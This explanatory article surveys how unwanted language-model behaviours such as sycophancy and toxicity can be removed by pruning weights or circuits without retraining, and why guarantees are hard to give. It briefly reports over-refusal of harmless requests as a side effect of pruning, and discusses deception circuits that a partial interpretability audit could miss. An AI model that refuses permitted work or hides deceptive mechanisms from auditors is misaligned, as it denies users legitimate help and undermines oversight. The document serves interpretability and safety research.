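# Removing unwanted behaviour from a language model by analysing and pruning its internals, without retraining

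## What it means to cut a behaviour out of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training on a very large body of text. Because nobody wrote these numbers by hand, developers can't look up the line that makes a model flatter its users or explain how to write malware. They usually try to remove such a behaviour by training the model further on examples of what it should do instead. Another approach is to search the network for the parts that produce the behaviour and switch them off permanently, leaving everything else alone. This could take little computation, and anyone with a copy of the weights could try it. Whether it works depends on how a network stores what it has learned.

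### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a way that much later work has adopted. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, hundreds long in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. It does no processing itself but carries information between layers, whose components are said to "read from" it and "write to" it.

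Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens: a head takes material from the streams of earlier tokens, in proportions that it computes afresh for each text, and adds it to the stream of the current one. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one token at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of intermediate values, passes each through a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original size. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) writes the update for token $j$ at layer $i$ in two steps, which in slightly simpler notation are

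$$m_j^{(i)} = r_j^{(i-1)} + \sum_k \mathrm{Attn}_j^{(i,k)}, \qquad r_j^{(i)} = m_j^{(i)} + \mathrm{MLP}_j^{(i)},$$

where $r$ is the residual stream, $k$ runs over the heads in the layer, and $m$ is the stream after the heads have written to it and before the MLP has. The formula leaves out some machinery, such as the rescaling of the stream before each component reads it, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defends this kind of simplification because it brings out the fact that many components add to one shared sum.

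A neuron is one of the intermediate values inside an MLP. It reads the stream through one column of the MLP's input matrix and writes to it through one row of the output matrix. A single weight is one entry in such a matrix. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that researchers can choose the unit, for example by splitting an MLP into neurons or merging all the heads of a layer into one block. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied models with roughly two to four billion weights, each of which had between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

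A connection, or edge, links two components when the later one can read what the earlier one wrote. A component's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a head in layer 2 can feed an MLP in layer 20 directly. The weight file has no separate number for this connection, which Elhage and colleagues treat as a "virtual weight", the product of the earlier component's output matrix and the later one's input matrix. Cutting one connection while keeping both components therefore requires changing how the model runs, whereas a weight, a neuron or a whole head can be set to zero in the file itself.

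### Circuits, ablation and pruning

A pathway is the set of components and connections that carry a behaviour from input to output. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) uses "circuit" in roughly the same sense, but it helps to reserve that word for a pathway that researchers have isolated as a subgraph of the model and tested by intervening on it. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time on sentences of this type. The paper traces most of this behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer later heads' attention away from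 "John", and others copy the remaining name to the output. A circuit is faithful to the extent that it reproduces, by itself, what the full model computes.

Researchers test claims like this by ablation, which means switching off part of the model to see what changes. In zero ablation, they set the output of a component, such as a head, to 0. This value is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset, in which case the damage comes partly from removing that offset. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference texts. Their reference texts were sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, so the average preserved the information that a name should come next but not which name.

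Researchers ablate part of a model to take a measurement, then restore it. Pruning removes the part permanently, for example by setting 1,000 chosen weights to zero and saving the file. Zeroing all of a head's output weights is equivalent to zero-ablating that head, and has the drawback just described. Specialisation instead keeps only the parts needed for a chosen task and discards the rest.

Pruning is difficult because many neurons respond to several unrelated features. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that this happens because a network can store more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions in the space of neuron values. The paper calls this superposition. In its simplest demonstration, a tiny network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When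 the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When they were rarely active, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes some interference, which does little harm as long as the features seldom occur together.

They were cautious about generalising from a small network trained on synthetic data to a real one. If language models work this way, though, deleting a neuron to remove one unwanted feature also deletes part of everything else that neuron carries. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads have the same problem.

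### Choosing what to cut

A recent experiment on sycophancy shows how individual weights can be chosen for removal. Sycophancy here means that a model endorses a claim it would otherwise reject because the user seems to believe it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) began with two sets of examples for each of two open models, which had seven and eight billion weights. The target set, for the behaviour to remove, contained 512 prompts and responses in which the model had given in to a user's wrong suggestion or unfounded doubt. The preservation set, for the abilities to keep, combined plain factual questions with ordinary instructions.

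Every weight then received an attribution score, an estimate of how much it contributes to a given output. Let $\ell$ be the loss on a response, which is low when the model finds the response likely. Setting one weight $w$ to zero changes the loss by approximately

$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}.$$

Suppose $w$ is 0.4 and the gradient $\partial\ell/\partial w$ is −0.05. The predicted change in $\ell$ from removing the weight is +0.02, so the response would become slightly less likely. The average of this change over the target set is the weight's target score, and a high score indicates that the weight supports sycophantic answers. For the preservation score, they averaged the absolute value of the change over the preservation set, because a change in either direction is unwanted. They left the weights with the highest preservation scores unchanged, ranked the others by target score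 and set the top 1,000 to zero, about one weight in ten million.

The formula is a linear approximation for one weight at a time and doesn't account for how a thousand simultaneous deletions interact. Shapira and colleagues therefore used it only to select weights, and measured every effect on the pruned model.

In data-guided analysis, the researcher runs the model on examples, scores its parts and then changes the weights once. Static analysis examines the weights without running the model on any input, as one might read a program's code without executing it. In the simplest case, one multiplies the matrix that turns tokens into vectors by the matrix that turns vectors back into token predictions. The product contains the model's crude predictions about which token follows which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

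Static analysis is appealing because it does not depend on anyone having thought of the right examples. However, how much an attention head draws from each token and which neurons become active depend on the text, so the weights are much less informative about when a component does something than about what it can do.

### How much training is still "without retraining"

Strictly, retraining is any further gradient update to the model's weights, including fine-tuning. But methods described as retraining-free differ considerably in how much optimisation they use.

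| Method | Use of gradients | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-free pruning | None | Chosen weights go to zero, the rest keep their values |
| Gradient-scored pruning | Scoring only, with no optimisation steps | Chosen weights go to zero, the rest keep their values |
| Learned mask | Many steps, applied to on/off switches | Frozen during the search; switched-off parts then go to zero |
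| Small adapter | Many steps, applied to a few added matrices | Original weights stay frozen, new trained ones join them |
| Full fine-tuning | Many steps, applied to the whole model | Any weight can change |

Gradient-free pruning can still use data, since someone can run a model on examples, record which neurons respond and delete those neurons without computing a gradient. The sycophancy experiment counts as gradient-scored pruning because it used the same backward pass as training, though it never took a training step.

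A learned mask is hard to classify. It gives no surviving weight a new value, so the strict definition does not count it as retraining, but an optimiser searches through many combinations of switches to find it and can overfit the examples, as training can. An adapter is better counted as retraining, because an engineer can usually merge the added matrices into the original ones, which produces an ordinary weight update. Pruning a network and then fine-tuning it to recover lost performance also counts as retraining under the strict definition, however small the cut.

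### Steering and filtering

Pruning sets weights to zero, whereas steering changes activations, the values that flow through the network while it processes a particular text. A typical steering method adds a fixed vector to the residual stream every time the model runs. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) presents one method that intervenes at run time and another that edits weights. The first turns down selected parts of the network, leaves all weights frozen and is reversible. The second uses gradients to locate toxic behaviour and makes a small permanent edit to the weights there. This edit isn't pruning, because the weights take new values instead of zero. Filtering acts on text the model has already produced and doesn't change the model's ability to produce it.

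When a model's weights are released publicly, users can run it without the steering code or the filter, whereas a pruned weight is missing from every copy. Pruning may also generalise better. Shapira and colleagues also tried steering vectors against sycophancy and found that they carried over to new questions and phrasings less reliably than pruning did.

### Finding the pathway, paying for the cut, knowing it worked

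A practitioner has to find the pathway that produces the behaviour, remove it without doing too much damage to the model's other abilities, and confirm that it is gone. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

A ranking of a model's parts can be good enough to guide pruning and still explain very little. Wang and colleagues can state what each group of heads in their circuit does. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) developed the scoring method behind the sycophancy experiment in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They make the narrower claim that the weights they prune are necessary for the behaviour, because removing them weakens it, but not sufficient, because a model with every other weight set to zero cannot function at all.

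Rankings also depend on the scoring method. Li and Subramani compared two methods on heads and MLP blocks and found that their circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. With one of the methods, circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Results also depend on whether the parts being ranked are heads and MLP blocks or individual neurons. With that same method, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks reduced performance on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating other tasks' circuits, so these parts are hard to cut without affecting other tasks. Neurons were more specific to their task but harder to identify, because they varied more between examples. Those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up around 4% of a typical example's circuit.

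The side effects of pruning depend on separability, meaning how far a behaviour can be reduced before other abilities suffer. In the sycophancy experiment, the pruned models scored close to the unpruned ones on standard benchmarks, the usual check, and could still learn arbitrary new labels from examples in the prompt. But they accepted corrections from experts, reference works and tools less often, even when their first answer was wrong and the correction was right. Shapira and colleagues had deliberately left examples of such corrections out of the preservation set to test whether sycophancy and useful updating share weights. When they repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 selected weights were the same. Adding such examples to the preservation set might have protected the useful behaviour, but with that much overlap it might also have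 left much of the sycophancy in place. Orgad and colleagues observed another side effect after pruning for harmful responses, which was over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

Checking that a behaviour is gone requires tests beyond the examples that guided the cut. Shapira and colleagues tested on a held-out dataset, new wordings and different kinds of pressure from the user, and compared the result with removing 1,000 random weights of similar size. Even such a thorough test can miss self-repair, in which other parts of the network take over the function of an ablated part. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that copy the correct name to the output only when the regular heads are ablated.

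Fine-tuning can bring a pruned behaviour back. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models on harmful examples, the models largely regained the ability to produce harmful answers, though some of the recovered text had the form of a harmful answer but no usable content. Pruning had disrupted the models' ability to produce those answers but left much of the underlying knowledge in place.

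## The proposals, and whether a model can be analysed like a program

In 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy invited researchers to apply for grants to work on AI alignment. Chris Olah, who had led much of the early work on circuits in image models, wrote the part of the call about interpretability, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) posted as *Interpretability* on the Alignment Forum. Olah compared a network's weights to the assembly instructions of a complicated program. Besides running tests, software engineers read each other's code and sometimes prove things about it, which turns up problems that nobody thought to test for. He argued that auditors might do the same for a neural network if researchers could translate its weights into algorithms that a person can follow.

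The call focused on finding problems and included little about removing them. Its main evidence came from CLIP, a model that links images to text. Researchers had found neurons in CLIP for religion, disability, pregnancy and other attributes that bias tests seldom cover. They could also see what some of these neurons did. For example, a neuron for Asian culture raised the probability of the phrase "I feel pressured". Olah acknowledged that the largest circuit anyone had reverse-engineered had about 50,000 weights, and that the best-understood network, an image classifier called InceptionV1, was about 30% explained, measured by neurons. He hoped that large models would turn out to have structure that made most of the work unnecessary. His hypothetical example of success was a subgraph for social reasoning that made up 0.1% of a model, where researchers could see any attempt to mislead users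 and would also know where to prune.

Some alignment researchers want to go further and remove whatever abilities a system does not need for its job, such as knowledge of virology in a customer-service model. They argue that testers can only look for failures they have thought of, whereas a model that lacks an ability cannot misuse it even in situations nobody foresaw. Ordinary safety training doesn't remove abilities. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow changes to existing mechanisms, so a little more fine-tuning can undo it. One objection to narrowing a model in this way is that a model with no concept of manipulation can't notice when a user is attempting it. Another is that a dangerous skill may consist of many facts that are harmless one by one, which leaves no obvious thing to delete.

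Sharkey and colleagues include changing a model's internal mechanisms among the goals of mechanistic interpretability, along with monitoring models and predicting what they will do in new situations. They expect deleting knowledge to be easier than editing it. But both probably depend on isolating the mechanism responsible, and Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge and abilities may belong to large, overlapping mechanisms. They reported that, as of 2025, interpretability-based unlearning methods that changed activations had not yet performed as well as the alternatives.

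A more everyday hope is to customise a model without training it. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot that uses only a limited vocabulary. The developer can set the probability of every forbidden token to zero just before the model picks one, which is much simpler than searching the network for whatever produces those words. This works for every prompt, without any understanding of the network, because the developer can list exactly what is forbidden and all output passes through that step. Flattery and bad medical advice can't be specified as lists of tokens, so the developer would still have to analyse the network to remove them without training.

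### Slicing programs

Programmers have tools for finding the parts of a program that matter to a particular result. Take five lines from an invented shop program:

```
1  total = price * quantity
2  tax   = total * 0.2
3  label = uppercase(name)
4  print(total + tax)
5  print(label)
```

Program slicing, which Mark Weiser introduced in 1981, finds the statements that can affect a chosen value. The slice for the number printed on line 4 contains lines 1, 2 and 4, and the slice for the label contains lines 3 and 5. If the shop no longer wants the label, the programmer can delete line 5. Line 3 is then dead code, because nothing uses its result, and a compiler can remove it automatically. This step is called dead-code elimination, and it also removes code that the program can never reach. Without lines 3 and 5, the program still prints the same price for any order.

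One would like to do roughly the same to a language model, removing the unwanted output and then everything that served only that output. The guarantee about side effects on other outputs holds because the two slices share no lines.

Weiser's version of slicing is static, so it covers any input. Bogdan Korel and Janusz Laski later proposed dynamic slicing, which finds the statements that affected a value in one run. A dynamic slice is usually smaller, but it may not apply to other inputs, because they may take a different route through the program.

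### Slicing networks

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, carried the dynamic version over to neural networks. Their tool, NNSlicer, handles convolutional networks, a type mostly used on images. It first runs the whole training set through the network and records each neuron's average value. Next it runs the examples of interest and records how far each neuron departs from that average. It then works backwards from the chosen outputs, one layer at a time, to estimate how much each earlier neuron contributed. For a neuron $i$ that feeds a later neuron $n$ through a weight $w_i$, the contribution is

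$$c_i = C_n \cdot \Delta y_n \cdot w_i\,\Delta x_i,$$

where $C_n$ is the contribution already assigned to $n$, and $\Delta y_n$ and $\Delta x_i$ are the departures of the two neurons from their averages.

Suppose $C_n$ is 1 and $\Delta y_n$ is 2. An earlier neuron with a weight of 0.5 and a departure of 3 gets a contribution of 3. Another with a weight of −0.1 and a departure of 1 gets −0.2. NNSlicer discards the smallest contributions as long as the resulting change in neuron $n$ stays within a threshold that the user sets. It keeps only the signs of the rest, since sizes are hard to compare across different operations, and adds up the signs over all the examples. Neurons and connections whose total isn't zero make up the slice.

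In one application, Zhang and colleagues cut an image classifier down to the slice for some of its categories. The smaller network could reach more than 80% accuracy without fine-tuning, and did better than networks pruned by other methods. A slice can therefore work on its own, but keeping the parts that serve a task is easier than removing one behaviour and keeping everything else. The method was also slow. On a network with 11 million weights, slicing took about nine minutes for a single image, or 45 seconds per image in batches, and current language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger.

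They also computed slices for adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. These slices differed so much from normal ones that a detector using the difference caught all the adversarial images, and 83% of its alarms were correct. If unusual inputs take unusual routes through a model, pruning based on slices from ordinary examples of a behaviour can miss the route that an attacker's prompt would use.

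NNSlicer is data-guided because it needs examples to make its comparisons. IRepair, a 2025 method for language models, also starts by locating a slice, but it then trains the weights in that slice, so it is a form of retraining.

### Where the analogy fails

A statement in a program either affects a value or does not, but Zhang and colleagues point out that nearly every neuron in a neural network affects every output to some degree. A strict static slice of a language model would therefore contain almost the whole model for any behaviour, and the slices for two behaviours would be nearly identical. NNSlicer gets smaller slices only by ignoring small contributions, so it cannot guarantee that the rest of the network has no effect on the output.

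Programs also have branches. The code that handles 29 February doesn't run on most days, and a programmer can study or delete it separately. A dense transformer, which uses all its weights for every token, has no such branches. An attention head that is irrelevant to a sentence still computes something and adds it to the residual stream. Some neurons output exactly zero on many inputs, but which ones do so changes from text to text.

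Mixture-of-experts models come closer to ordinary code. They replace each MLP with several smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. An expert that the router passes over is a bit like a branch the program did not take. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long review of interpretability research for AI safety, mentions models with 8 to more than 256 experts in a layer. It also points out that changing the activations in one layer can alter which experts the router picks in later layers, so removing a part may also redirect the computation that follows.

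Networks can contain dead code in the strict sense. If all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, deleting it doesn't change the network's output on any input. This makes the network smaller but can't remove an unwanted behaviour, because the parts that produce the behaviour do affect the output, and some of them also contribute to other behaviours.

An invented example with two neurons shows what sharing costs. Let $A$ be the strength of an unwanted behaviour and $B$ the strength of a useful one:

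$$A = 0.9\,n_1 + 0.1\,n_2, \qquad B = 0.5\,n_1 + 0.5\,n_2.$$

When both neurons have the value 1, both behaviours are at full strength. Cutting neuron 1 removes 90% of $A$ and half of $B$, while cutting neuron 2 removes only 10% of $A$ and the other half of $B$. Removing $A$ completely requires cutting both neurons, which also removes all of $B$. A static slicer can't help here because both neurons belong to both slices. An attribution score would show that neuron 1 is the better one to cut, but cutting it would still remove half of $B$.

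One alternative would be to prune single weights instead of whole neurons. In these equations, neuron 1 connects to $A$ with a weight of 0.9 and to $B$ with a separate weight, so one could set the first to zero without affecting $B$. A real transformer doesn't have a separate connection for each behaviour, because its neurons all write to the shared residual stream. Pruning single weights therefore helps only if the two behaviours happen to depend on different weights, and one has to run experiments to find out.

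Sharing also makes the network harder to interpret. Olah gave the example of an auditor looking for bias. If a neuron for "female" excites a neuron for "nurse" and inhibits one for "doctor", the auditor can be fairly sure the network is biased. If a neuron that responds to wheels, women and trees excites one that responds to cars, nurses and waterfalls, the same bias may be there, but the auditor can be much less sure of it.

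### What a guarantee would have to cover

Software engineers call a static analysis sound if its conclusions hold for every possible input. A sound slicer may include a few statements that turn out not to matter, but it never leaves out one that does. For a model $f$ and its pruned version $f'$, the ideal would be a proof of two statements:

$$f'(x) \notin U \ \text{ for every input } x, \qquad d\big(f'(x), f(x)\big) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in } K.$$

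Here $U$ is the set of unwanted outputs, $K$ is the set of inputs that the model should handle as before, and $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. The first statement means that the behaviour is gone, and the second means that the useful abilities are preserved to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

Testing can't establish either. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ prompts of just ten tokens, and a test set covers only a tiny fraction of them. A proof could cover them all, but someone first has to define $U$ precisely enough for a computer to check. That is easy for a list of forbidden words, but nobody has a formal definition of sycophancy, which depends on what the user believes and on what the model would have said otherwise. Sharkey and colleagues add that for systems that act in the world, the proof would also need a model of the surroundings, which may be impossible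 to formalise.

Even with a good definition, the computation is difficult. In bound propagation, a common method, the analyst starts with a range for each input value and works out, layer by layer, what range each neuron could fall in. If the final range contains no bad output, then no input in the starting range can produce one. However, the calculated ranges tend to be too wide. For example, if an input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other, the true result is always 0. But the simplest form of the method records only that each copy lies between 0 and 1, so it gives a range from −1 to 1, which is correct but not very useful. Better versions keep track of some of the relationships between neurons, but they require more computation.

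Most work of this kind has dealt with small regions, such as all the images that differ from a given photograph by a barely visible amount. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the idea to circuits in vision models. It uses neural network verifiers, programs that prove such statements automatically, to search for circuits that agree with the full model across a region of inputs. It can also certify that a circuit still agrees when the activations patched into the network vary within a set range. The resulting circuits had much stronger robustness guarantees than those found by standard discovery methods, whose reliability depends on the examples used.

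This would be valuable for pruning, because it would show that the remaining parts could perform the task without the removed ones. But a region around one photograph doesn't extend to a different photograph, and for language models the inputs that matter most are rewordings and new contexts, which may not be numerically close to the original prompt.

### Proofs built on explanations

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding how a network works, rather than treating it as an arbitrary set of numbers, could make proofs about all inputs feasible. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could test every one to find the true accuracy,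 which averaged 99.92%.

They then worked out how the models did it. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. This explanation was complete enough to base proofs on, and they wrote 102 versions that used it to different degrees.

The simplest proof uses none of the explanation and runs the model on every input. Another proof takes less computation because it uses the way the head mixes the numbers it reads. For the input 5, 9, 40, 12, Gross and colleagues show that the model must be right if it is right on every simpler sequence that uses only these numbers, ends in 12, has 40 as its maximum and contains at most one other number, such as 5, 5, 40, 12. So they only have to check the simpler sequences. The proofs that take the least computation use the whole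 explanation. For example, they treat all sufficiently small numbers together because the head mostly ignores them.

Every proof must account for the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues set these parts to the values that would do the most damage, rather than to zeros or averages, a method they call pessimal ablation. If the model still gets the right answer, the unexplained parts can't have been needed for it.

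The results show how much is lost by assuming the worst case. In this table, $v$ is the number of different tokens, and the accuracies are averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | How the cost grows with $v$ | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | $v^5$ | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check simpler sequences | $v^3$ | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Use the full explanation | $v^2$ | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
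| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | $v^2$ | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof is a real success for the idea, since it needs about four million times less computation than the first and loses fewer than five percentage points. The next step down is a much worse trade-off, saving a factor of 16 and losing 25 points. With tens of thousands of tokens, however, even computation that grows with $v^3$ would be enormous, so one would need the loosest kind of proof, which takes the least computation.

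These percentages are lower bounds on average accuracy, so a model with a proven bound of 95.31% could still be wrong on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. That may be acceptable for a claim about competence. But someone who wants to show that a model never explains how to make a nerve agent would need that number to be zero, or would need to know exactly which inputs it included.

Gross and colleagues found that better explanations led to better proofs, as the same type of proof gave a higher bound in models whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs, including later work that builds on them, as a way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should allow a proof that is both short and tight. Even without a full guarantee, this could help someone deciding what to prune, because a loose bound is a sign that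 the explanation is missing part of the mechanism.

### Why the bounds loosen as models grow

The gap between 99.92% and 70.2% arose in a model with a single layer. Gross and colleagues trace the difficulty to small errors that have no visible structure. The model's attention scores come from several matrices multiplied together. One component of the product is about 620 times larger than the next, so replacing the product with that component introduces little error. But multiplying the matrices out takes a lot of computation, so they also tried simplifying each matrix separately. This produced several small errors, with no explanation of how they combined. The proof had to assume the worst combination, which was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error and made the bound worthless.

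A rough calculation shows why this gets worse with size. A neuron might add up 10,000 inputs with weights of ±0.01, where each input is uncertain by up to 1. If all the errors push the result in the same direction, it is off by 100. If they are independent, they mostly cancel, and the result is typically off by 1 or less. After three such layers, the worst-case error is a million, while the typical error has hardly changed. With 100 inputs and weights of ±0.1, the worst case grows tenfold per layer instead of a hundredfold. So the worst-case bound is looser in wider models, and the effect multiplies with each layer.

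In real networks the errors mostly cancel, or the networks wouldn't work as well as they do. A proof has to explain why they must cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation a person could understand. They suggest that researchers might in future settle for estimating what typically happens. This seems sensible for predicting average performance but less reassuring for safety, because attackers deliberately search for atypical inputs.

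Their models also lacked MLPs and the rescaling steps that language models use, and even in this simplified setting they could not find an efficient way to verify the copying part. Sharkey and colleagues describe the result as a glimpse of what verification might look like, but think current interpretability is far from being able to prove nontrivial properties of large, general systems.

### From explanation to guarantee

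A weaker goal than proof is a complete inventory of a model's components. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that if researchers could list every component and describe what each one does, even crudely, they might see that none of them relates to biological weapons, and predict that the model can't help anyone build one. This would require a complete list, which current methods don't produce.

Barez and colleagues worry that people will treat a partial analysis of a model as complete. In their hypothetical case, a team examines 30% of a model's computation, finds no circuit for deception and concludes that there is none, although one could be in the other 70%. Even if a team finds a circuit that is sufficient to produce a behaviour on the test examples, other circuits may produce it too. The team could remove the circuit it found, report success and miss a backup pathway.

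Much current work adds further uncertainty because it studies a more readable stand-in for the model, such as a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the model's activations as a larger set of features with few active at once. Two networks can give the same outputs by different methods. Barez and colleagues argue that the original model may therefore contain a mechanism for deception even if the stand-in does not. They consider the absence of such a mechanism from the stand-in far from a useful guarantee where safety is critical.

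Even careful explanations of simple networks have needed revision. Barez and colleagues describe small networks trained to combine the elements of mathematical groups, a generalised form of arithmetic. One team published an explanation of the algorithm in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed a different one. A third then showed that both explanations were incomplete, though each had looked convincing on the evidence available. Sycophancy in a large language model is harder to explain than a single well-defined task, so the first explanation of it will probably be incomplete too.

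They conclude that interpretability should be one part of a broader defence rather than a "standalone guarantee of safety". They want researchers to combine it with behavioural tests, deliberate attacks and, where possible, formal verification, and to state exactly how much of the model they examined. For example, evidence can support the claim that there is "no deception circuit among the tenth of components with the highest attribution scores", but usually not the claim that there is none anywhere in the model. Similarly, a practitioner who prunes a model can report that a behaviour disappeared from certain tests after a certain cut, but can't rule out that some prompt will still bring it out.

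## Experiments that read the weights without running the model

Researchers can learn some things about a large language model from its weights alone, usually starting by translating weight vectors into words. A few groups have used these translations to decide which parts of a model to switch off. They chose the parts without using any example text, but still had to run the altered models to measure the effect.

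### Translating weights into words

A model picks its next token by scoring every token in the vocabulary. Each score is the dot product of the final state of the residual stream and a stored vector for that token. Because every layer adds to the same stream, one can compute the same scores for anything a layer might write to it, including a row of weights.

In the simpler type of MLP, used in GPT-2, neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines what it responds to, and a value vector $v_i$, which it writes to the stream. Leaving out constant offsets, the MLP computes

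$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i,$$

where $x$ is the incoming stream and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Suppose $v_i$ is (2, 1), the token "kg" has the vector (0.9, 0.3) and "novel" has (−0.5, 0.4). The dot products are 2.1 and −0.6, so this neuron makes "kg" more likely and "novel" less likely whenever it is active. Sorting the whole vocabulary by this score gives a list of words that describes the neuron.

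Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, found that individual value vectors often promote a recognisable concept. They used this finding to steer GPT-2's predictions and reduced its toxicity by almost half. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, read the key vectors and the matrices inside attention heads in the same way. A key can be read this way because the tokens with the highest dot products with it are those that would activate the neuron most if they were in the stream.

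The translation depends on several simplifications. Dar and colleagues ignored biases, the constants that many layers add to their results, and layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before a component reads it. They treated normalisation as changing only a vector's length, not its direction. This is approximate, because standard layer normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number. In theory, reading the keys requires an inverse of the embedding matrix, the table of token vectors, but they used the transpose because the top few words from the usual inverse represented a vector poorly. The method also requires a model that turns its final state into token scores with a single matrix, as GPT models do.

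The main justification for these choices is that the results look sensible. When Dar and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on film reviews and translated the changes in its weights, they often got words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". But much of a model remains unreadable this way. They gave examples of neurons whose key and value concern the same topic, such as months or organs, choosing pairs that shared at least 15% of their top 100 words. Only about 5% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium had such pairs. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, the main limitation is the assumption that a model's intermediate states use the same coordinates as its output vocabulary.

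### Searching for a topic and deleting it

If weight vectors and words share a space, one can search the weights for the vectors closest to a word. Dar and colleagues tried this on a small scale by averaging the vectors for "cm", "kg" and "inches" and listing the nearest value vectors. *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?* (Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a removal method based on this idea, tested on models with 355 million to 176 billion weights.

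To remove knowledge about chief executives, they took the embedding of the token "CEO" as a query $q$ and compared it with every key vector $w$ in every layer, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q, w) = \frac{q \cdot w}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert w \rVert}.$$

They then set the closest vectors to zero. Zeroing a neuron's key leaves only its bias, so the neuron no longer responds to the text. They ran separate searches over value vectors and over the weights of attention heads. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the search can also select vectors that are too short to have much effect.

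Armengol-Estapé and colleagues had each model name the chief executives of 500 large American companies. As a control, they also had it name the capitals of countries, since those answers should not depend on the deleted vectors. They compared each cut with removing the same number of randomly chosen vectors. They ran the random removal five times for models below ten billion weights and once for larger ones. The table gives accuracy in percent after they removed 2% of the key vectors.

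| Model | CEOs, targeted cut | CEOs, random cut | Capitals, targeted cut | Capitals, random cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium (355M) | 41.38 | 83.12 | 88.43 | 92.97 |
| OPT-1.3B | 18.50 | 86.80 | 98.12 | 97.37 |
| OPT-6.7B | 7.23 | 86.63 | 100.00 | 98.09 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 13.60 | 75.88 | 70.78 | 96.01 |
| OPT-66B | 23.72 | 90.45 | 81.82 | 81.82 |
| Bloom-176B | 15.00 | 87.31 | 99.23 | 99.78 |

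These accuracies are probably relative to what the intact model could answer, since GPT-2 medium scored 97.69 after a random cut of 0.1% and is unlikely to know the head of nearly every large company. Either way, in every model, searching for one word found vectors that mattered far more for this task than random ones. The result was clearest in OPT-6.7B, which named almost no chief executives correctly after the cut but lost no accuracy on capitals. GPT-NeoX was the exception on the control task, and Armengol-Estapé and colleagues suggest that longer training may have spread its knowledge over more neurons. They found no relation between a model's size and how well the method worked. Two versions of OPT-1.3B further trained to follow instructions behaved much like the original.

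However, the cut was large. Removing 2% of the key vectors in OPT-6.7B removes some 40 million weights (about 10,000 vectors of 4,096 weights each), whereas Shapira and colleagues removed 1,000 weights to reduce sycophancy. After a cut of 0.1%, OPT-6.7B still scored 69.05 on chief executives. The search ranks the vectors but doesn't determine how many to remove, so choosing that number requires running the model.

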